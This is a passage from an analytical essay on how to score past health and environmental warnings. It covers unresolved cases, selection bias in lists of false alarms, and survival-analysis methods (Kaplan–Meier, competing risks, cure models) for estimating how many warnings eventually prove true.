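False warnings about slow harms probably take longer to settle than true ones. IARC's rules make it harder to refute a warning than to prove one, and the history of food irradiation shows how much work refutation can take. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon because animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed more than 400 studies of irradiated food and found only five sound enough to support the food's safety on their own. Researchers normally allow a safety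 margin by giving animals much larger doses than people would get, but the animals refused to eat heavily irradiated food.

Hansen and Tickner note that people often describe irradiated food and saccharin as among the most tested hazards ever. Few products get this much attention. A false warning about an obscure solvent might stay unresolved indefinitely because nobody will pay for the studies that could settle it. Leaving out such cases makes warnings in general look more reliable than they are.

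### Counting them as false

Counting unresolved warnings as false puts the burden of proof on the people who gave them. This makes the estimated share of true warnings too low at first, but the estimate improves as the warnings age and more of the true ones are proved.

In a hypothetical set of 16 warnings from the same year, eight are true and eight are false, so the correct score is 50 per cent true. Scientists prove two of the true warnings after 10 years, two after 30, two after 50 and two after 70. They refute two of the false ones after 35 years and two after 60, and never settle the other four.

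| Age when scored | Vindicated | Refuted | Unresolved | Unresolved left out | Unresolved counted as false | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2 | 0 | 14 | 100% | 13% | 13–100% |
| 40 years | 4 | 2 | 10 | 67% | 25% | 25–88% |
| 80 years | 8 | 4 | 4 | 67% | 50% | 50–75% |

After 80 years, the only warnings still unresolved are false, so counting unresolved warnings as false gives exactly the right answer. Leaving them out still gives 67 per cent. But at 20 years, an assessor who counts them as false would be badly wrong, concluding that seven warnings in eight fail.

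A list usually mixes old warnings with new ones, so the share that came true depends partly on how many recent warnings it contains. If an assessor adds five-year-old warnings to a list, that share will fall, even if the added warnings are as good as the older ones. Reliability can therefore appear to decline from one list to another only because the second list is more up to date.

### Reporting the range

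Counting every open case as false and then every one as true gives a range that always contains the right answer, provided the settled verdicts are correct. The width of the range is the unresolved share of the list. Half of the 64 cases are open, so the range covers 50 percentage points, from 44% to 94%. Someone who thinks most warnings fail and someone who thinks nearly all come true could both accept it, so it gives little help to a person deciding how seriously to take a new warning.

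Both ends of the range are also implausible. For the upper end to be right, nightlights would have to cause leukaemia and fizzy drinks would have to cause cancer of the oesophagus, and the better-supported claims about industrial chemicals would have to be true as well. The lower end would require all of these claims to be false. Publishing the range at least lets readers see how much is still unknown, which they can't tell from a single figure of 88 or 44 per cent.

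### Five open cases since then

Some of the 32 are now closer to being resolved. One is the claim that Teflon, the non-stick coating, causes health problems. The main concern was PFOA, a chemical used to make the coating. IARC classed PFOA as carcinogenic to humans in 2023. It relied on animal experiments and on biological changes in exposed people because the evidence from cancer cases was limited. The classification vindicates a warning about PFOA, which had reached workers and the drinking water near factories, but not a warning about cooking with a finished pan, which contains little or no PFOA.

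IARC classified DEHP, a chemical that softens plastics, as possibly carcinogenic, changed that to not classifiable in 2000, and returned to possibly carcinogenic in 2011, so the cancer warning is still open. But the European Union classes DEHP as presumed to damage human fertility and unborn children, and both the EU and the United States have restricted it in toys. An assessor who accepts official classifications based largely on animal evidence could mark the reproductive warning as vindicated.

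European regulators banned bisphenol A from baby bottles in 2011. The FDA withdrew its approval for that use a year later because manufacturers had already abandoned it, but made no finding that it was unsafe. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut the daily amount it considered tolerable by a factor of 20,000, citing effects on the immune system. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disputed the calculation and proposed a limit a thousand times higher. Officials have become more worried, but they disagree about whether ordinary exposure does harm, so the case remains unresolved.

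Acrylamide, which forms when people fry or bake starchy food, is a similar case. It causes cancer in animals, and in 2015 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it potentially raises the risk for people of all ages. The same review found the human studies limited and inconsistent.

Warnings about the health risks of genetically modified crops have come about as close to refutation as warnings with no deadline usually do. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones, though they acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect. This finding does not cover environmental claims or crops developed later.

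If the Teflon and DEHP warnings move to "real" and the one about modified crops moves to "false", the 64 cases become 30 real, 29 unresolved and five false. The possible share of real warnings narrows from 44–94 per cent to 47–92 per cent. The five cases show that the unresolved group contained both true and false warnings, and that a verdict often depends on exactly which harm the assessor wrote down. But they are cases that regulators cared enough to study, which makes them a poor sample of the 32 originally unresolved and no guide to how the rest will turn out.

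### Who chose the cases and who judged them

These percentages are not base rates for warnings in general, because most of the cases came from a handful of books by critics of regulation. For 28 of the 88 cases, Hansen and Tickner's table cites *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, from the American Council on Science and Health, a group that campaigns against what it sees as needless health scares. Critics looking for false alarms would presumably pick the warnings that seemed weakest to them. Even so, many turned out to be real, including ozone depletion, which Bast, Hill and Rue had listed as a false alarm in a 1994 book, six years after scientists accepted the proof.

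The definition of a false positive works in the opposite direction. Hansen and Tickner wanted to know how often governments regulate harmless things, so they counted a false alarm only if a government had acted on it. That condition is irrelevant to scoring warnings. For example, the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism began with a 1998 study of 12 children and was refuted by large studies that found no association. The table lists it as an "unregulated alarm" rather than a false positive because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

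If all 11 unregulated alarms were counted as false, the share that came true would be 65 per cent with the unresolved cases left out, and the range would run from 37 to 80 per cent. Not all of them were false, since the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured women. But the earlier figure of 88 per cent depends heavily on having only four false cases, so reclassifying even a few of the 11 as false would lower it noticeably.

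The verdicts on the 88 cases are also disputed. The cases first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which concluded that worries about false positives were no reasonable argument against precaution. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) called it an excellent idea to test precaution against past cases, but objected that the article had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" without demonstrated harm. According to Cox, the article treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper limits as true values and statistical associations as known causes. It also took an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin were real. Criteria like these could make a harmless substance count as a real risk, which might explain why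 so few false alarms turned up.

In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that judging the literature involves some subjectivity and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. But they say they made their method as transparent as possible so that others could repeat it, and that with so many cases they feel confident in the main findings. The transparency is a merit, but the number of cases does not resolve Cox's objection, because a criterion biased towards "real" is biased the same way in every case, and adding cases will not cancel the bias.

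How much Cox's objection matters depends on which figure an assessor uses. Suppose he is right about half of the 28 risks classed as real, and those 14 move to unresolved. That leaves 14 real, 46 unresolved and four false. The share of real risks among resolved cases falls from 88 to 78 per cent, but the lower end of the range halves, from 44 to 22 per cent. The upper end stays at 94 per cent because it counts unresolved cases as true. Acrylamide, dioxin and most of the other disputed chemicals have harmed animals, so readers will be closer to Hansen and Tickner if they accept animal evidence, and closer to Cox if they want demonstrated harm in people.

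### Waiting for the verdicts

An assessor can avoid most unresolved cases by admitting only warnings that have had plenty of time to be resolved. Mazur's 31 controversies, taken from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, are an example of this waiting-period method. When Mazur published his own verdicts in 2004, many of which differed from the 1977 verdicts, the most recent controversy was 33 years old.

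The main difficulty is deciding how long to wait. Of the six lags measured for asbestos, tobacco, leaded petrol and CFCs, a 30-year wait would have covered three and a 40-year wait five, but covering all six would have taken 61 years. Even that may be too short, since the histories leave out warnings that are still unproved. A longer wait includes more of the warnings that take decades to be proved right, but it leaves fewer warnings to count. In 2026, a 40-year rule would exclude every warning made since 1986.

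Waiting longer also does not guarantee that a warning will be resolved. The ACSH review dates a scare over weedkiller on cranberries to 1959, and warnings about the sweetener cyclamate and the food colouring Red Dye Number 2 to 1969 and 1976. Hansen and Tickner still listed all three cases as unresolved in 2013, after 54, 44 and 37 years. American regulators had banned both cyclamate and the dye, which probably left less reason to study them.

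Mazur judged every warning to be either valid or a false alarm, which he had to do to report that 18 of 31 were valid. Resources lists the cranberry scare among the false alarms. Hansen and Tickner also cite his book as calling mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate false alarms, but they judged both to be real risks. Changing those two verdicts would raise his share of valid warnings from 58 to 65 per cent. An assessor who uses this method should therefore report how many old cases required a close judgement.

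The sample of thirty-one cases is also small. Even if it were a random sample of the controversies of its time, the true share could be anywhere from about 40 to 75 per cent. But it was not random. Lawless's team started with more than 200 episodes from the popular news and picked 45 that seemed representative, without following strict criteria. They excluded occupational hazards, so the list could not have included the early warnings about asbestos workers. A review in Choice, quoted on Routledge's page for Mazur's book, pointed out that nobody had made a comparable study of warnings that were "unheeded, unhyped, and later proved true".

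A list of warnings whose outcomes are settled lets an assessor look for signs that distinguish true warnings from false ones. Mazur found that warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at established institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen campaigners. Heavy promotion in the news made no difference. But Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* warned about DDT, was not working at a research institution, and dividing 31 cases by source leaves only a few in each group. The pattern also comes from newspapers of the 1950s and 1960s and may no longer hold, and no one can check it on recent warnings until their outcomes are settled too.

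### Predictions with a deadline

Some warnings name a date, which makes them much easier to settle. Two of Hansen and Tickner's four false positives did so, and a single season was enough to refute each. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture expected a fungal disease, southern corn leaf blight, to destroy a large part of the maize harvest, as it had the year before. The blight returned but did much less damage. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and officials feared an epidemic in the next flu season. The government vaccinated 40 million people, but the strain did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

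A prediction that an event will happen within ten years can come true at any time in that period, but nobody can call it false until the period ends. An assessor who checks a set of these predictions early will find some successes and no failures, however bad the predictions are.

Suppose forecasters made 100 such predictions in 2010 and another 100 in 2018. In each group, 40 come true, at an even rate of four a year. By the end of 2023, the 2010 group has 40 successes and 60 failures. The 2018 group has 20 successes after five years, no failures and 80 predictions still open. Counting every settled prediction gives 60 successes and 60 failures, a success rate of 50 per cent. The correct rate is 40 per cent, which the 2010 group alone gives.

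Under this rule, the assessor scores a whole group of predictions together, after the deadline has passed for all of them. Until then, the assessor sets aside the 20 early successes from 2018 along with the 80 open cases, even though the outcomes of those 20 are already known. Including the early successes would be fair only if the assessor could also include the failures from the same group, which have not happened yet. Leaving them out feels like throwing away good evidence, and people are most tempted to break the rule when an early success is famous.

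A prediction that something will *not* happen by a certain date has the opposite pattern. An accident in the second year immediately refutes a prediction of ten safe years, but the prediction can be confirmed only after all ten years have passed. Early scoring therefore unfairly favors people who predict harm over people who predict safety.

Most warnings about slow harms have no deadline, but an assessor can supply one by asking what share of warnings were proved within 40 years of being made. Each warning then has a definite answer after 40 years. One that is still open counts as "not proved within 40 years", which remains true even if it is proved later. The share proved by the deadline is therefore a minimum for the share that will eventually come true. This method leaves out a warning that has gone 39 years without proof, even though that record is informative. Survival estimates can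 use the partial record, but they require some assumptions about how long proof takes.

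## Estimating the share of warnings that come true

Medical researchers have a similar counting problem with new drugs, because some side effects come to light only after years on the market. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) examined 548 drugs that American regulators approved between 1975 and 1999. By 2000, 56 of them (10.2 per cent) had left the market for safety reasons or gained a "black box" warning, which alerts doctors to a serious risk. But after allowing for how long each drug had been on sale, the researchers estimated that a new drug had a 20 per cent chance of being withdrawn or gaining such a warning within 25 years.

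The two figures differ because most of the drugs had been on sale for much less than 25 years. The crude count treats a drug approved in 1998 as safe, even though there had been little time for problems to appear. Pemoline, a stimulant approved in January 1975, got its first black box warning, for liver damage, almost 23 years later. Only drugs approved by early 1977 had been on sale that long, so pemoline has to be counted as one case among those few drugs rather than among all 548.

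A 2014 study extended the list to 748 drugs approved up to 2009. According to The Hospitalist's *Expediting drug approvals may compromise safety*, 114 of these gained black box warnings and 32 left the market for safety reasons. The estimated chance of either within 25 years was now about one in three. Half of the black box warnings came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years, whereas in the first study half of all warnings and withdrawals came within seven. The 12-year figure leaves out withdrawals, which tend to happen early, but the longer study also gave slow side effects more time to appear.

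The cases in these studies are products, not warnings. Observation starts when a drug goes on sale, whether or not anyone has raised a concern, and the outcome is a black box. So neither 20 per cent nor one in three is a base rate for warnings. But an assessor can use the same method on a list of warnings, because it counts each open case only for as long as somebody has observed it.

### Kaplan–Meier estimates

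The method is named after the American statisticians Kaplan and Meier, whose 1958 paper *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* introduces it with an example much like the light bulb test. An engineer wants to know what share of items last two years. She tests 100 items, of which 30 last one year and 15 of those last two. After the first year she adds another 1,000 items, and 250 of them are still working when the test ends a year later.

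The waiting-period method uses only the first batch, which gives 15 per cent, and discards the other 1,000 items. If she leaves out only the 250 items whose two-year outcome is unknown, she gets 15 out of 850, or less than 2 per cent. That is far too low because it counts the second batch's early failures but none of the items that might have lasted.

Kaplan and Meier's solution is to estimate the survival rate for each year separately. All 1,100 items went through a first year, and 280 (25.5 per cent) survived it. Only the first batch went through a second year, and half of the 30 items that started it survived. Multiplying 25.5 per cent by one half gives an estimated two-year survival rate of 12.7 per cent.

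The same steps work for warnings, with proof in place of failure. In an invented set of ten warnings, scientists proved three, after 12, 25 and 40 years, and refuted two, after 6 and 20 years. The other five are still open after 3, 8, 15, 30 and 50 years. The crude share that came true is 30 per cent, and the share among resolved cases is 60 per cent.

The assessor orders the warnings by age rather than calendar date and calculates the share still unproved at each age when scientists proved one. An open warning stays in the calculation until its present age, then drops out. For now, a refuted warning also drops out, at the age when it was refuted. By year 12, the two open warnings aged 3 and 8 and the one refuted in year 6 have dropped out. Scientists prove one of the seven that remain, so six-sevenths are still unproved.

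| Age | Warnings remaining | Proved at that age | Fraction left unproved | Running share unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 86% |
| 25 years | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 64% |
| 40 years | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 32% |

The last column multiplies the fractions together. With 32 per cent unproved after 40 years, the estimated share proved is 68 per cent. In general, the share still unproved at age *t* is the product, over every age *j* up to *t* at which scientists proved a warning, of

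1 − *d*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ,

where *n*ⱼ is the number of warnings remaining just before that age and *d*ⱼ is the number proved at it.

The estimate stops at 50 years, the age of the oldest open warning, because the list has no information about what happens later. It is also very uncertain. Kaplan and Meier's formula gives a standard error of 25 percentage points, mostly because the last step depends on only two warnings. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) note in *Survival Analysis Part I* that this problem is common at the end of a survival curve, and suggest cutting the graph off before follow-up ends.

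### Counting refutations

More data would reduce the uncertainty, but it would not fix a flaw in the method that makes 68 per cent too high. The Kaplan–Meier calculation assumes that a warning that drops out has the same chance of later proof as the warnings that remain. That is reasonable for an open warning aged 8, which dropped out only because the list was drawn up before it got any older, but it makes no sense for a warning that scientists have refuted.

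*Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* gives an extreme example. Five patients each receive an artificial hip. Three later need it replaced, and the other two die without needing a replacement. The true share replaced is 60 per cent, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 100 per cent because the method treats the two who died as if they would eventually have needed replacements too.

Death is a *competing event* here, an outcome that rules out the one being counted. Refutation likewise rules out proof of a warning. The assessor can account for this by estimating the *cumulative incidence* of proof, the share of all warnings proved by a given age when refutation is also possible. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) describes the calculation in two steps. The assessor first calculates the share of warnings still open at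 each age, treating a warning as closed once it is either proved or refuted. Then, at each age when a proof occurs, the assessor multiplies the share still open by the fraction of remaining warnings proved at that age and adds the result to a running total. The assessor keeps a separate running total for refutations.

| Age | Outcome | Warnings remaining | Share open just before | Share resolved at that age | Proved so far | Refuted so far | Still open |
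|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | Refuted | 9 | 100% | 1/9 of 100% = 11.1% | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 12 years | Proved | 7 | 88.9% | 1/7 of 88.9% = 12.7% | 13% | 11% | 76% |
| 20 years | Refuted | 5 | 76.2% | 1/5 of 76.2% = 15.2% | 13% | 26% | 61% |
| 25 years | Proved | 4 | 61.0% | 1/4 of 61.0% = 15.2% | 28% | 26% | 46% |
| 40 years | Proved | 2 | 45.7% | 1/2 of 45.7% = 22.9% | 51% | 26% | 23% |

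The estimate is now 51 per cent proved, 26 per cent refuted and 23 per cent still open. The proved share fell 17 points from 68 per cent only because the Kaplan–Meier calculation had treated the two refuted warnings as if they could still be proved. The warning refuted in year 6 represents 11.1 per cent of the total, and its assumed 68 per cent chance of later proof had added 7.5 points. The warning refuted in year 20 represents 15.2 per cent, and its assumed 62.5 per cent chance had added 9.5 points.

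The error can be small at first and then grow. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* (Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues, 2011) compares the two methods on 84,843 Danish hip replacements. After five years, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of implant failure was 4.3 per cent and the cumulative incidence was 4.1 per cent. After ten years, when more of the patients had died, the figures were 8.5 and 7.2 per cent. Warnings about slow harms tend to be refuted late, so ignoring refutations may change the estimate little for a list of recent warnings but a lot for a list of old ones.

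Ranstam and colleagues still see a use for the Kaplan–Meier figure, because a patient considering surgery can learn from it roughly how long the hip will last if she lives. The figure has no comparable use for warnings. A dead patient's hip might well have failed if she had lived longer, but a refuted warning would not have come true if scientists had never investigated it.

Cumulative incidence does not solve the shortage of old cases. If scientists had refuted the third warning in year 40 instead of proving it, that one verdict in ten would have moved the estimate by 23 points, to 28 per cent proved and 49 per cent refuted.

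### False warnings and slow ones

After 50 years, 23 per cent of the invented warnings are still open. The share of true warnings is 51 per cent if all of these are false and 74 per cent if all are true. To narrow that range, an assessor needs a way to tell false warnings from true ones that are slow to be proved.

Cancer researchers have the same difficulty with patients who have not relapsed. Some have been cured, and others will relapse later, but on the day of the analysis they look alike. The usual tool is a *mixture cure model*, which treats the patients as a mixture of the two groups. For warnings, the event is proof, and the "cured" cases that never have it are the false warnings. The model is

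*S*(*t*) = (1 − *p*) + *p* · *S*ᵤ(*t*).

Here *S*(*t*) is the share of all warnings unproved at age *t*, *p* is the share that are true, and *S*ᵤ(*t*) is the share of true warnings unproved at that age. If 60 per cent of warnings are true and scientists prove half of the true ones within 30 years, the share of all warnings unproved at 30 years is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. As scientists prove the remaining true warnings, *S*ᵤ(*t*) falls to zero and *S*(*t*) levels off at 0.4, the share that are false.

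Once the curve levels off, an assessor can read *p* from it. Before then, very different values of *p* can fit the same data. In the table, 40 per cent of the warnings on list A are true, and scientists prove them at an even rate over 30 years. On list B, 80 per cent are true, and scientists prove them at an even rate over 60 years.

| Age | List A: share proved | List B: share proved |
|---|---|---|
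| 10 years | 13% | 13% |
| 20 years | 27% | 27% |
| 30 years | 40% | 40% |
| 45 years | 40% | 60% |
| 60 years | 40% | 80% |

The two lists are identical for the first 30 years and differ only after that, so telling them apart requires more than 30 years of follow-up. Adding more warnings of the same age would not help, because even a thousand of them would follow the same line for those 30 years. Statisticians call follow-up *sufficient* when it outlasts the slowest case that will ever have the event, which here means the slowest true warning.

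If follow-up is too short, an assessor who reads *p* off the end of the curve will get too low a figure (Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2023, *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes*). This is because true warnings that are not yet proven count as false. The error from fitting a smooth curve is harder to predict. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of six cancer trials, each analysed at two dates. The early estimates of average survival sometimes differed considerably from the later ones, and nobody could have predicted in which direction.

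A long flat stretch in the curve can wrongly suggest that the true cases have run out, as Yuen and Musta (2024) warn in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*. For example, scientists proved five of the six harms from asbestos, tobacco, leaded petrol and CFCs within about 33 years of the warning, but took about 61 years to prove the sixth, which was from leaded petrol. An assessor with 60 years of follow-up on all six would have seen no new proof for the last 27 years and might have concluded that the sixth warning was false.

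### Testing whether follow-up is long enough

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend three checks before fitting a cure model. The first is to ask experts whether some cases could plausibly never have the event, and how late the event can happen. Warnings easily meet the first part of this check, since some are certainly false. The second check is to look for a level stretch in the Kaplan–Meier curve, with events becoming rarer before it begins.

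The third check is numerical, and the tutorial illustrates it with a trial of 261 leukaemia patients. The last recorded event, such as a relapse or death, came after 4.6 years, and the longest follow-up was 7.3 years, so the final 2.7 years contained no events. One test counts the events in the 2.7 years just before the last event. If there were many, and then none for an equally long time, the events have probably run out. The trial had 19 events in that period, above the test's threshold of 9.41.

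Another method, called RECeUS, begins by fitting several curves with and without a cured group. If a curve with a cured group fits best, the method sets two further conditions. The estimated cured share, 1 − *p*, must be more than 0.025. The ratio

*r* = *S*ᵤ(τ) / *S*(τ)

must be less than 0.05, where τ is the longest follow-up. This ratio compares the share of susceptible patients who have not yet had the event with the share of all patients who have not. The leukaemia trial passed easily, with a cured share of 0.32 and a ratio of 0.006.

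The ten invented warnings fail the first numerical test. The last proof came in year 40 and the oldest open warning is 50 years old, so the test counts proofs between years 30 and 40, and there is only one. A list of 40 warnings, half of them true, could pass only if scientists had proved at least ten of the 20 true ones in the equivalent period. RECeUS is also hard to pass. If half of all warnings are true, a ratio below 0.05 means fewer than about one true warning in 39 can still be open. A list with 20 true warnings would therefore fail if even one slow case like leaded petrol were still open.

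A small list might still pass the test for a bad reason. Adding one very old open warning lengthens the final period without proofs. This also lengthens the period in which the test counts proofs, so it counts more of the existing ones. Xie and colleagues found in simulations that this test declares follow-up sufficient too often, especially when follow-up is long. Their own test assumes instead that follow-up is sufficient and looks for evidence against it. In one set of simulations with 400 cases, 30 per cent of which would never have the event, it detected insufficient follow-up only 13 to 65 per cent of the time. With a few dozen warnings, passing either test would be weak evidence that follow-up is sufficient.

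Some fairly small groups do pass, so size is not the only obstacle. In one of the tutorial's examples, a group of 106 children who had received a second bone marrow transplant met the RECeUS criteria for a cure model, partly because relapses and deaths usually came early and the longest follow-up was almost 18 years. By contrast, the outcomes of warnings about slow harms come late, and most of the cases are recent.

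The estimate also depends on the quality of follow-up. In a trial of 48 transplant patients, the data up to 1.6 years gave little support for a cure model, but the data up to one year did support one. The researchers had monitored patients actively for only the first year, so they suspected that later reporting was less reliable. Most open warnings are followed less closely than those patients were. A chemical that nobody has studied since 1990 has not really had 36 years of follow-up.

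Some collections of warnings do get prompt attention. When reports from doctors and patients suggest that a drug may have an unrecognised side effect, the FDA publishes a "potential safety signal", which is close to a warning in the sense used here. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) counts 603 of them from 2008 to 2019. By the end of 2021, 322 had led to regulatory action, 91 had led to none, and 190 were unresolved. But the FDA had resolved 93 per cent of the 399 signals that were at least three years old, so an assessor who used only those would have few unresolved cases.

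An FDA decision does not prove that a warning was correct. Researchers looked for published studies on a subset of the resolved signals. Of the 57 signals with relevant research, only 17 had at least one study that supported the FDA's action. The agency may have had unpublished evidence. Either way, an assessor who counts regulatory action as confirmation is using a lower standard than the one applied to asbestos or tobacco.

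Cancer can occasionally return after 20 years, and no study lasts long enough to exclude that. Yuen and Musta therefore suggest a more realistic standard, which treats follow-up as sufficient if no more than, say, 1 per cent of susceptible patients will have the event after it ends. Their test still requires the user to name a time after which the event is almost impossible. Cancer doctors can often do that from experience. Nobody has a reliable latest date for warnings, because the best-documented lags come from lists that leave out the slowest cases (right truncation).

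*A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-Up Time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) also calculates how much longer to wait, by extending a fitted curve until the share of susceptible cases still waiting falls below a chosen level. Suppose scientists prove half of the remaining true warnings every 30 years. The unproved share of true warnings would then fall to 5 per cent after about 130 years and to 1 per cent after about 200. These figures depend on the curve keeping its shape long after the data end, which we cannot confirm from a short list.

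### Borrowing the lags from older cases

When a list is too young for the assessor to work out a lag distribution from it, the assessor can use one from elsewhere. If scientists prove half of true warnings within 30 years, they will have proved about half of the true warnings on a list of 30-year-old warnings, so doubling the number proved so far gives an estimate of the total. If the warnings differ in age, the assessor takes each warning's age, finds the share of true warnings that scientists should have proved by that age, and adds up these shares. Dividing the number of warnings proved so far by this sum gives *p*.

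The next table applies this method to 100 hypothetical warnings, 21 of which scientists have proved correct. Each of the three right-hand columns uses a different guess about how quickly proof comes.

| Age | Number of warnings | Proved by then, fast | Proved by then, medium | Proved by then, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 40 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 30 years | 40 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| 60 years | 20 | 100% | 90% | 70% |
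| **Estimated share true** | | **38%** | **50%** | **75%** |

In the medium case the sum is 4 + 20 + 18 = 42, so the estimated share is 21/42, or 50 per cent. The crude share, 21 per cent, is too low in all three cases. But the estimate doubles from the fast column to the slow one, and it is hard to choose between them from the list alone.

The four histories do not show which lag distribution is right either. Scientists proved three of the six harms within 30 years, which matches the medium column. But the six are not a random sample of true warnings, because all of them have been proved. Even if they were, the share of all true warnings proved within 30 years could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent, a wider range than the table covers. An assessor who uses this method should publish the estimates for several lag distributions, as in the table, and say where each distribution came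 from.

### When newer warnings are different

All these estimates assume that older and newer warnings have the same prospects. *Reporting of loss to follow-up information in randomised controlled trials* lists this among the main assumptions of a Kaplan–Meier analysis, where it means that a patient's chances do not depend on when she joined the study. Kaplan and Meier give the example of a surgical technique that changed five years before the analysis. The change affects only patients with less than five years of follow-up, so the long-term record of earlier patients may be a poor guide to how later ones will do.

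*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) compared drugs approved before and after a 1992 law meant to speed up approvals. At up to 16 years of follow-up, 26.7% of the newer drugs had gained a black box warning or left the market, compared with 21.2% of the older ones. The researchers could not tell whether the law caused the difference, but either way, a forecast for the newer drugs based on the older ones would probably have been too optimistic.

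Warnings could become more or less reliable over time. Better instruments might let scientists make sounder warnings and prove them faster, while easier publishing might encourage people to make more careless ones. A list might contain 40 warnings that are at least 40 years old, of which 20 are true, and 40 that are 20 years old, of which ten are true. If scientists prove half of the true warnings within 20 years and the other half in the next 20, a Kaplan–Meier estimate from the whole list would put the share proved true after 40 years at 46 per cent. The correct figure is 37.5 per cent for the whole list and 25 per cent for the recent warnings, which are the ones people usually want to judge.

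An assessor can look for this problem by comparing the groups at the same age. At 20 years, scientists had proved ten of the 40 old warnings and five of the 40 newer ones. This is some evidence of the problem, but with such small groups the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also cannot show whether the newer warnings will fall behind later.

If the list records only ages and outcomes, even this comparison is impossible. Kaplan and Meier point out that such data can always fit a model in which dropping out is unrelated to the outcome, along with many models in which it is related. The assessor has to collect more information, such as the date of each warning, group the warnings by it, and make a separate estimate for each group. Kaplan and Meier's "reduced-sample" estimate, which is the waiting-period method, is a useful check because it requires no assumption about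 how recent warnings will turn out.

### Harm that somebody prevented

A warning can also become impossible to test because people acted on it. In the 1990s, engineers warned that many computer programs stored the year as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing this "Y2K" problem, and few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000. Sceptics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, and pointed to countries such as Italy that had done much less and also had little trouble. Defenders of the warning replied that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from repairs made by foreign suppliers.

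Whether the Y2K warnings came true depends partly on what they claimed. An unconditional prediction of widespread failure was wrong. A claim that unrepaired programs would mishandle the date was right, and programmers could check it by setting a computer's clock forward and watching some of the programs fail. The claim most people remember, that failures would have been disastrous without the repairs, is much harder to score because nobody could observe what would have happened without them.

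Researchers can seldom speed up a slow harm to test a warning about it, so an early ban can leave the warning unresolved. This might have happened with ozone if countries had replaced CFCs sooner.

Medical statisticians face a version of this problem with breast cancer patients who have their ovaries removed as a precaution. Satagopan and colleagues treat the operation as a competing event because it greatly reduces the chance of ovarian cancer. Counting these women as ordinary patients who have not developed the disease would make ovarian cancer look rarer than it is among women who keep their ovaries.

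The choice can make a large difference on a short list. Suppose the oldest of the ten invented warnings, still open after 50 years, concerned a product that a government banned in year 15, before much harm could appear. The assessor could ignore the ban and count all 50 years as time without proof. They could instead count only the first 15 years and assume that the warning had the same prospects as the others still open. Or they could treat the ban as a competing event.

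| Treatment of the banned product | Proved | Refuted | Ended by the ban | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all 50 years | 51% | 26% | not counted | 23% |
| Stop the clock at year 15 | 70% | 30% | not counted | 0% |
| Treat the ban as a competing event | 60% | 27% | 13% | 0% |

Counting all 50 years is the worst choice if the ban ended the exposure, because 35 of those years could not have produced evidence. Stopping the clock at the ban is better, but it assumes that governments choose what to ban without regard to whether the warning is true. If officials tend to ban the more dangerous products, warnings about those products would have been more likely than the rest to be proved true, and the estimate is too low. If officials respond mainly to public alarm, the estimate could be too high. Treating the ban as a competing event avoids guessing what would have happened without it,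 but leaves 13 per cent of the warnings unresolved.

Even after a product is restricted, evidence from people exposed elsewhere or earlier can sometimes show whether a warning was correct. A ban in one country does little to hide a harm if people in another keep using the product, and workers exposed before the ban may still fall ill decades later, as they did with asbestos. An assessor should therefore record when each restriction began, how much exposure it ended and where exposure continued. If exposure ended early and almost everywhere, it is fairest to report the share of such warnings separately and give the base rate as a range.

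## When years without harm count against a warning

A base rate describes a group of warnings, but people usually want to judge a single one. If the group is a fair comparison, its base rate is the probability that a new warning is true when somebody first makes it. Each later year without proof or refutation is further evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives how much that evidence should change it.

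### Revising the chance as a warning ages

Imagine 200 new warnings, of which 100 are true. Half of the true ones will take more than 40 years to prove, and nobody ever refutes a false one. Suppose the lags are *exponential*, meaning scientists prove the same fraction of the remaining true warnings every year. After ten years they have proved 16, leaving 84 true warnings open alongside all 100 false ones. The chance that an open warning is true is now 84 in 184, or 46 per cent, down from 50 per cent at the start.

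In general, let *p* be the chance at the start, *S*ᵤ(*t*) the share of true warnings still unproved after *t* years, and *F*(*t*) the share of false warnings still unrefuted. The chance that a warning is true and still open is *p* · *S*ᵤ(*t*), and the chance that it is false and still open is (1 − *p*) · *F*(*t*). An open warning must be one or the other, so the chance that it is true is

*p* · *S*ᵤ(*t*) / [*p* · *S*ᵤ(*t*) + (1 − *p*) · *F*(*t*)].

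The table starts every warning at 50 per cent and varies the other assumptions.

| Median lag of true warnings | False warnings refuted | Chance true after 10 quiet years | After 40 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
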